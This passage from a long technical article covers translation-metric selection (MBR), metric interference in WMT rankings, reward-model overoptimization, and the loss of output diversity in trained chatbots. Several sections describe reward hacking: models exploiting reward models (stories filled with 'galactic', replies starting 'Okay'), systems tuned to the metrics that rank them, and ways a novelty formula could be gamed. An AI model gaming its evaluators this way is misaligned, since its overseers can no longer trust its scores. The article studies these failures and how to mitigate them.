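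By construction, MBR favours the central candidate. Suppose four of five candidates score 0.8 against each other, and the fifth scores 0.3 against each of the four and they score 0.3 against it. Each of the four averages (3 × 0.8 + 0.3)/4 = 0.675, and the fifth averages 0.3. The fifth loses however good it is. (Some versions also compare each candidate with itself. If that adds a score of 1, the averages become 0.74 and 0.44.)

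*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that uses the idiom "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see the outbreak coming. It reports that a standard search for the most probable translation produced "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the system assigned their versions probabilities several million times lower. Such wording would hardly ever appear among 1,000 candidates, and if it did, MBR with a word-overlap metric would discard it.

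The five-candidate example assumes that similarity is the same in both directions. A learned metric need not be symmetric, because it predicts how a person would rate the first text given the second. Suppose the fifth candidate is clearly the best, and the metric scores it 0.9 when compared against each of the others, but scores each of the others only 0.7 when compared against the fifth. The fifth then averages 0.9 and the others 0.775. MBR still picks the candidate that is central according to the metric, but that candidate may share few words with the rest.

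### Improbable translations that experts preferred

Freitag and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in a 2021 WMT news test and used several metrics to choose among them by MBR. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM. The baseline was beam search, the usual way of looking for a system's most probable translation. The table gives some of the English–German results.

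| Method | BLEU | Log-probability | BLEURT | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | −11.4 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | −24.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

The translations chosen by BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, were far less probable and overlapped less with the reference. The experts still scored them significantly better than the beam search translations. Major errors of inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. All the metrics scored the same candidates, so BLEURT gave its choices higher scores than the probable wordings that BLEU selected.

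This is good evidence that a learned metric need not push a system towards common wording, but it has two limits. The experts' preference for BLEURT's choices was not statistically significant in the German–English half of the experiment. Also, most random samples are less probable than beam search output, so BLEURT's choices may have been unusual compared with that output but fairly ordinary compared with the other candidates.

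BLEURT also overrated the translations it selected, scoring them above the human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, although the experts gave them an error score about four times as high. With candidates from a smaller, weaker translation model, MBR raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered professional raters' scores from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6. With the larger model, MBR had raised the raters' scores from 4.47 to 4.67.

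Reranking by quality estimation gave even worse results. Freitag and colleagues applied two of the best reference-free metrics of the time to the larger model's candidates. The selected translations were even less probable than those chosen with BLEURT, and raters gave them 4.05 and 3.44, well below beam search. Some were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR mostly avoids this because a nonsensical candidate tends to score badly against all the others, though an excellent candidate that differs from the rest can be rejected for the same reason.

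### Why selected translations are overrated

Selection inflates scores even if a metric has no bias. Suppose the quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric's random error has the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 128 candidates will score about 37 points above average, but only about 18 of those points reflect quality. The rest is error, because choosing the highest score tends to pick candidates that the metric overrates.

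Checking the result with another metric helps only if that metric makes different mistakes. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will overrate the selected translation by about 9 points.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, using 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The table shows a few of their automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs.

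| Selected with | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its best score to its own selections. MetricX and XCOMET also gave high scores to each other's selections, while chrF scored both sets of selections well below the output of greedy decoding. These scores can't show which metric was right, so Kovacs and colleagues had people annotate errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

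Selecting with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases, including selection with MetricX for Chinese–English, raters found the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly higher. The selected translations often read better but were less accurate. In Chinese–English user reviews, selecting with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 and raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36.

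In one source text, someone phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. This is a serious mistake, though the English is ordinary. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MBR with a metric like MetricX compares candidates only with each other, without using the source, so an error that many candidates share can be selected.

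COMET-22 and CometKiwi both scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one, which suggests that combining metrics could help. The best method ranks all 128 candidates under each metric and keeps the one with the best average rank. A translation ranked 1st by two metrics and 80th by two others has an average rank of 40.5, so the method would choose one ranked 20th by all four instead. Human raters scored the best ensemble, which combined learned and word-overlap metrics, significantly higher than greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs.

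An ensemble can't remove an error that its members share. Schmidt and colleagues' fine-tuned metrics all scored the log entries from chemical plants too low, so the average of their scores would also be too low.

Kovacs and colleagues' result also limits how far the earlier BLEURT result applies today. They suggest that selecting translations by a single metric used to help mainly by improving fluency and style, which modern language models leave little room to improve. Gemini's greedy output already scored better than the professional reference translations. They also checked whether selection by metric worked less well in fields that the metrics' training data covers poorly, such as speech transcripts and posts from the social network Mastodon, but found no clear effect.

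### Interference with other metrics and with LLM judges

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to build and evaluate a system. They found a weak form of this when they used metrics to select training data. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen by one of three metrics, and each metric gave its highest score to the version trained on its own selection. But most metrics, including BLEU and chrF, also gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to one trained on random data, so much of the improvement was probably real.

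MBR produced stronger interference. On English–Chinese, choosing among 20 candidates with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. For about 63% of sentences, the two metrics still agreed on whether selection had helped.

Pombal and colleagues also tried MBR with two language models built for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese–English.

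| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore (closer to 0 is better) | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.8 | 47.0 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.0 | 47.2 |
| COMET-22 | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.3 | 48.9 |

Both judges scored their own selections much higher and each other's slightly higher, while COMET-22 and chrF scores fell. So LLM judges are vulnerable to the same kind of interference. No human rated these translations, so the table doesn't show how much of each gain was false.

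WMT's 2024 evaluation included human ratings. A version of the Tower translation model that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Switching to another metric would not have corrected this. In comparisons involving this system, soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 with COMET, 0.822 with MetricX and 0.820 with XCOMET. Pombal and colleagues' correction uses scores from other metrics to predict what the COMET score would have been without interference. Its accuracy was also 0.828, or 0.835 when they fitted it to the output of all the other systems. The correction helped a little more in comparisons with the strongest rivals.

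### The 2025 rankings, before and after human evaluation

WMT's 2025 evaluation shows the effect across many systems. To give participants a ranking before the human ratings were ready, the organisers combined two LLM judges with MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that this ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ranking.

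The table compares the two rankings for a few systems in three language pairs.

| Language pair | System | Automatic position | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 |
| | In2x | 2 | 9–16 |
| | Mistral Medium | 10 | 2–5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 11–16 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 2 |
| | Command A | 15 | 3 |
| English–Korean | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 1–3 |

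The human ranks are given as ranges where the ratings did not separate systems, and they include the human translation alongside the systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner in the human evaluation, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 pairs.

The organisers suggest this is probably because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it on scores from XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge, both closely related to evaluators in the automatic ranking. In2x used MBR. Despite its training on metric scores, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters in 10 language pairs.

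It also did not make the model's translations uniformly literal. In a follow-up on 40 Serbian documents, an annotator marked passages that departed from the source but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's output, about the same as in Gemini's, compared with 4.2% in the human translation and roughly 1% or less for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. GemTrans, another system trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest share, at 5.7%. The evidence is limited to one annotator and 40 documents, but it is the opposite of what a strong novelty penalty would predict.

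### Egyptian Arabic

In the Arabic results, metrics did penalise correct output. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in most published text. The table combines their human scores with metric scores from the preliminary ranking.

| System | Human score | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | GPT-4.1 as judge |
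|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 |
| Online-B | 1.7 | 0.627 | 0.288 | −7.1 | 67.4 |

Human scores this low suggest that the raters treated the last two systems' output as being in the wrong language. All three trained metrics still scored it above the output that raters liked, even though XCOMET and MetricX had a human reference to compare it with. Interference might explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's high metric scores, but Online-B is a public translation service and probably not tuned to these metrics.

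Choosing by metric score here would replace a less commonly written variety with a more common one, although this isn't strictly a novelty penalty, because the Standard Arabic translations were not equally good answers. The GPT-4.1 judge put the systems in the right order. Its prompt named the target language, which quality estimation metrics usually aren't given, though it was also judging its own translations.

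Kocmi and colleagues describe a similar risk for speech translation. The metrics use an automatic transcript as the source, so a system that correctly translates what the speaker said can lose points when the transcript is wrong.

The 2025 organisers also used the automatic ranking to decide which systems people would rate, so a system that the metrics badly underrated might never have reached a human rater. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that the next evaluation would instead have people rate every system. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data, which covers 48 systems and more than 560,000 marked errors.

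### Training on metric scores

Reranking can only choose among translations a system already produces, but reinforcement learning changes the system, so a type of output that was once rare can become common. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of translations, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more probable. If three translations score 70, 80 and 90, the third becomes more probable and the first less so.

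Earlier attempts used BLEU as the reward, and it was unclear how much the reward contributed. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) found that a constant reward, which carries no information about quality, improved BLEU about as much as using BLEU itself. They attribute this to training concentrating the system's probabilities on words it already favoured. Such training can therefore make output more common even if the metric doesn't favour common wording. GRPO avoids this particular effect because it compares each translation's score with the average, so when all the scores are the same, no translation is reinforced.

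Training on a metric can improve translations, but it can also fail badly. Direct Quality Optimization, introduced in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. It improved a multilingual system in all its languages, even when the training covered only some of them, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. However, Pombal and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models trained to maximise BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

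### Common text or strange text

Whether optimisation leads to common or strange text depends on two things: how a metric scores unusual text on average, and how widely its errors vary. Suppose a system produces 100 candidates, of which 10 are unusual, and both kinds are equally good. The usual candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If scores are independent and normally distributed, an unusual candidate wins this often:

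| Scores of the unusual candidates | An unusual candidate wins |
|---|---|
| Same average and spread as the usual ones | 10% |
| Average 1 point lower | 0.6% |
| Same average, standard deviation of 1.5 | 42% |
| Average 1 point lower, standard deviation of 1.5 | 12% |

A consistent penalty of one point almost eliminates unusual candidates. Larger errors have the opposite effect, because only the highest-scoring candidates are selected. In the last row, the metric penalises novelty severely, but unusual text is still selected slightly more often than it would be by chance. The unusual candidates selected are the ones the metric overrates most, which may not be the best.

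MBR with BLEU resembles the second row because it kept to probable wording. The reference-free metrics that selected translations unrelated to the source are closer to the third. A metric that pulled its scores for unfamiliar text towards the average, in line with the statistical argument about shrinkage, would have been less likely to score those translations highly. The amount of unusual text in an optimised system's output is therefore a poor guide to whether the metric penalises novelty.

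## Training language models on reward scores and the loss of variety

Developers train chatbots to score well on reward models, much as translation researchers optimise their systems to score well on metrics. The trained chatbots give less varied answers than the base models they started from. The reward model could cause this by penalising unusual answers, but so could narrow training examples, a training objective that favours the majority, or the removal of mistakes.

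### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of what happens when a language model is optimised for high reward scores. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

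The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The gold score *R* fitted one curve for choosing the best of *n* answers and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

(These coefficients are unrelated to the typicality bias α and the KL penalty β.) For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score is 0.99 with 16 answers, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

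Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if the errors were independent and normally distributed, expected quality would always rise with the proxy score, though by less than the score suggests.

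So the proxies overrated some unfamiliar answers, which is the opposite of a novelty penalty. They may also have underrated good unfamiliar answers, but the experiment would not show this, because optimisation selects for answers that the reward model overrates. And if the gold model itself scored typical text higher, the experiment would treat that as a difference in true quality.

A large *d* can mean that a model gives strange answers or that it keeps repeating a normal one, so *d* also doesn't measure how unusual the answers are. For example, an ordinary 100-token answer might have an average surprise of 0.5 nats per token under the starting model. A model that always gave this answer would have a KL divergence of 50 nats, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000 samples.

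*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

### Stories that all mention galaxies

Overoptimising a reward model can make a language model's outputs repetitive. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel experiment on counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost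 zero to about 60%.

The narrowing here clearly comes from optimising against the evaluator, but it doesn't look like the result of a novelty penalty. "Galactic" is an odd word in a story about a divorce, and a reward model that penalised odd wording would have discouraged it. A reward model can reduce variety by overrating one unusual feature, because training then teaches the language model to use that feature everywhere.

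### Which stage of training removes variety

Most chatbots are trained in several stages, only some of which use an evaluator. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and an embedding model measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

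| Version | Example answers (SFT) | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from training on example answers (SFT), before any preference training. Most of the drop in surprise in OLMo-2 and Zephyr stories also came at this stage. Think's examples came from only two other language models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and was trained further on examples from more sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. The breadth of the examples therefore seems to matter a great deal, although Karouzos and colleagues did not vary it on its own.

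DPO removed little from Think because little was left. It took 23 of the 62 points that Instruct still had, or 37%. Some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT judge, so this is where an evaluator's taste could have acted most directly. But DPO accounts for only 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost, and the judge for some unknown part of those. (The two models that wrote Think's examples had been through reinforcement learning themselves, so part of the SFT loss may be inherited from evaluators further back.)

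Other studies place the loss later in training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk and colleagues, 2024) found that training against a reward model made summaries less varied. Skobelev and colleagues note that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. These findings are compatible with the Olmo results if each stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left.

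SFT needn't make a model's outputs less varied. In experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, training on enough human examples moved variety towards the human level. On survey questions, three of their four models at first gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did (by the median ratio), and all four ended close to the human rate. Think probably lost variety because of the examples it imitated.

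Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Losses that aren't the evaluator's fault

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, so nearly all the variety lost there had been among wrong answers.

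The loss of variety is harder to assess in stories because they have no correct answer. The variety of Olmo's stories fell by 63%, yet a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety and won about half their comparisons. An LLM judge biased towards predictable writing might exaggerate the improvement, but that bias is unlikely to explain all of a 97% win rate.

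The training objective can also narrow a model's outputs even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each equally often. A Bradley–Terry reward model that predicts these votes correctly will score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under the standard KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. It gives A 98% of the time, though 40% of people preferred B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that both training with a reward model and DPO exaggerate majority preferences in this way.

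Variety can fall even without a learned evaluator. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers made models' answers less varied, even on questions the models had not yet solved, where no answer had earned a reward. The researchers think the models came to concentrate on one answer to each question they had solved, and that this tendency carried over to the rest.

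### A million poems

A model whose ordinary output has little variety may still be able to produce other kinds of output. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for rarer output by having 16 open models write 1,130,888 English poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects.

The poems are very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But with about 70,000 poems from each model, many rarer choices also appeared. Each model rhymed at least 9,817 different pairs of words within two lines of each other, the lowest count coming from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the highest reaching 20,077. The models used most of these pairs very rarely. The most common 1% of a model's rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection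 of 1,442 human poems.

That comparison probably overstates the gap. If the human collection has 2,000 different pairs and a model's has 20,000, the top 1% is 20 pairs for the human collection and 200 for the model's. Two hundred pairs will cover a larger share of the rhymes than 20, even if one poet wrote both collections. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would give a fairer figure. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that the human collection is far smaller and that published poets are a high standard.

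All 16 models had finished training, so the study can't show which stage made them repetitive. It also makes no claim about the quality of the poems. Some of the rare words are dubious, such as "unrelentless", which appears in 20 Qwen poems.

Rare good choices may also be hard to reach. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that 14 models assign to possible next tokens. Most of the probability went to a few acceptable tokens, while the other acceptable tokens were far down the list, mixed with unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature therefore adds errors along with variety. Filtering out the errors also removes some acceptable tokens, and these losses multiply over successive steps. A filter that keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each step leaves only 0.5% of them reachable after 50 steps. Verbalized sampling recovers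 some variety through the prompt, but changing the probabilities themselves takes further training.

### Preferring the rarest good answer

Two methods build a reward for unusual answers into DPO. For an answer *y*, let *g*(*y*) be the log of its probability under the model being trained minus the log of its probability under the reference model. With a preferred answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, the usual DPO loss is

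$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β*g* in place of a reward model's score. Minimising it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep this loss but change how the pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then selects the rarest answer near the top of the score range as the preferred one and the most common answer near the bottom as the rejected one. A setting, ρ, determines how much of the range counts as near the top or bottom. The table shows five imaginary answers with ρ = 30%, where rarer answers are those the language model gives a lower probability.

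| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model | Usual DPO | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | preferred | |
| B | 9 | 3% | | |
| C | 8 | 0.1% | | preferred |
| D | 2 | 4% | | rejected |
| E | 0 | 0.2% | rejected | |

Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before DivPO training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers measured variety as the number of different names, places and jobs divided by the number of valid outputs. DivPO raised this ratio by up to 30% over the original model and up to 46% over online DPO, in which the model generates new preference pairs as it trains. In story writing, DivPO increased variety by 75% with win rates similar to standard methods.

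DivPO depends on the reward model scoring good unusual answers highly enough. If the reward model took two points off answer C for its odd wording, C would score 6 and miss the cutoff of 7, and training would favour B instead. DivPO can offset the objective's narrowing effect and a mild novelty penalty, but a severe penalty would keep the best unusual answers out of the pool. The cutoff is also relative to the other scores, so one very bad answer scoring −10 would lower it to 4 and let in mediocre answers as long as they were rare.

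### Weighting creative examples

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, start from human judgements of creativity instead. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object, and at least two people had rated each response. From the English part they made about 42,000 pairs, with the response rated more creative as the preferred one. They then multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight,

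$$w=\lambda_d\,\delta+\lambda_n\,\nu+\lambda_s\,\xi+\lambda_q\,\gamma$$

where the λs are settings and the other four terms describe the preferred response, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Diversity, δ, is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt. Novelty, ν, compares how far apart in meaning its words are with the same figure for those other responses. Surprise, ξ, is its perplexity under a Gemma model, and quality, γ, is a reward model's score. A pair with a weight of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a weight of 0.1.

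The weights can't reverse a human choice, so a bizarre response that people rated as uncreative remains the rejected one, however novel the formula scores it. This protects the method from rewarding nonsense. It also preserves any distaste the raters had for unusual ideas, though they were at least looking for creativity.

Llama and Mistral models trained this way gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than both GPT-4o and the same models trained with ordinary DPO or SFT, while quality stayed high. Ismayilzada and colleagues report gains in both automated and human evaluations. The human evaluation is better evidence because the automated scores measure the same qualities the training emphasised.

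Other methods add variety to the objective directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the model a bonus for exploring, which made summaries 17% more varied with a small Gemma model and 6% more varied with a larger one, at similar reward-model scores. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes the model's output probabilities as even as a limit on quality allows, and reports more variety and higher quality than standard training.

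### Correcting the reward model

If the reward model is at fault, developers can try to fix it before using it to train a language model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five habits common in chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one habit at a time, then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Averaged over the habits, the models' choices differed from the majority vote in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half.

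The bias may begin with small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a habit such as jargon correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

The proposed fix, counterfactual data augmentation, takes pairs in which neither answer shows the habit and has GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The reward model then trains on the new pair, with the original good answer still marked as preferred. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues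 attribute the rises to overcorrection, because the reward models had originally favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often.

The same approach could counter a novelty penalty by rewriting the *preferred* answer in unusual wording and keeping it labelled as preferred. Used alone, this would teach the reward model to favour unusual wording. The training data would also need rejected answers in equally unusual wording, so that the wording no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

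### Gaming a formula for novelty

A formula for novelty is an evaluator too, so a model could learn to raise its score without writing anything original. The formulas above would make this fairly easy. Misspellings increase perplexity. The novelty term ν is an absolute difference, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning, such as a string of near-synonyms, can score as high as one that connects distant ideas. In the DivPO experiment with invented people, the training reward checked only that the output had the right format and fields, so a made-up name like "Qrelda" would have passed and counted as variety.

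This problem is more serious when the formula scores the model's own output during training. Ismayilzada and colleagues calculate their weights from a fixed set of human responses, so the model can't increase them by writing something stranger. DivPO is more exposed, especially when it keeps drawing new pairs from the model as it trains. In the experiment with invented people, a separate reward model still rated the quality of DivPO's output higher than that of ordinary DPO trained in the same way, so severe gaming of the formula seems unlikely there. In another task, however, Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct that reward model because it didn't penalise answers with the wrong number of words.

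Fixed rules also tend to move repetition elsewhere. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 language models and tried to stop them reusing names such as Elara and Elias. When a prompt banned the common names, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names found in real civil registers fell by more than half. A much better method was to ask for several sets of names and choose among them using a running count of names already used. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the names stayed about as realistic as before.

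Baldo and colleagues saw the same displacement in training. They added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling reward model's data, each setting a good reply against one with a habit that the first language model had exploited. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on the test set, but the language model trained on its scores still exploited it, mostly through different habits. Monitoring the replies during training worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read a sample of new replies and wrote penalties for any habit the reward model seemed to encourage. With this monitoring, the final benchmark score for stories was 60.5 instead of 54.8. A novelty bonus would probably need similar supervision, with people reading some of the output, since a language model may miss habits it shares with the model in training.

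## How reward models are tested, compared with translation metrics

Monitoring a language model for unwanted behaviour during training helps, but finding the reward model's faults beforehand would be better. Translation researchers have checked evaluators against human ratings for two decades. Gehrmann, who thinks reward models and metrics do much the same job, argues that reward-model developers have made little use of this experience. The main differences are that a metric usually covers one task while a reward model has to cover many, and that developers use a reward model's scores to train language models as well as to report results.

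### Two separate literatures

Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on reward models and as many on metrics, from 2021 to 2025, and sorted the works they cite. Fewer than 10% of citations were to work in the other field. In reward-model papers, almost 40% of citations were to other work on reward models or reinforcement learning. Gehrmann sorted the cited papers by words such as "metric" and "reward" in their titles or abstracts, so the method could miss a translation paper that uses only the term "quality estimation". Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures.

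Gehrmann also ran two experiments to test whether the two fields, which rarely cite each other, have anything to learn from each other. The first used a test from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual benchmark for reward models. An evaluator sees two translations of the same source and has to pick the one that human translators rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder half of the test and compared it with two far larger LLM judges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

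| | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese, but lost by 12 and 18 points on translations into English and had the lowest average. Its 86% on English–Chinese was only slightly above the 85% reached by two other judges that Gureja and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B.

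Each column covers only 100 pairs. If CometKiwi and GPT-4o disagreed on 31 of the English–German pairs, a 7-point lead means CometKiwi was right on 19 and GPT-4o on 12. More than a quarter of the time, two equally good evaluators would produce a split at least that uneven. If disagreement was similar in the other comparisons, the 18-point loss on Chinese–English is the only gap clearly not due to chance. The experiment shows that a small specialised metric can compete with general models on its own task, but not that it is better than they are.

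The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries. The task was to decide whether the original article supports a summary. A metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's training data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements. The best LLM judge had a correlation of 0.50 and an accuracy of 74%. The comparison favours the metric, because it could learn the annotators' habits as well as the task. The annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they all make independent mistakes at the same rate, a perfect judge would match a single annotator about 84% of the time, so the LLM judges still had room to improve.

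Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of the summaries. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that they rely on similar features. Schmidt and colleagues found that translation metrics share mistakes, and LLM judges may too.

### How the benchmarks work

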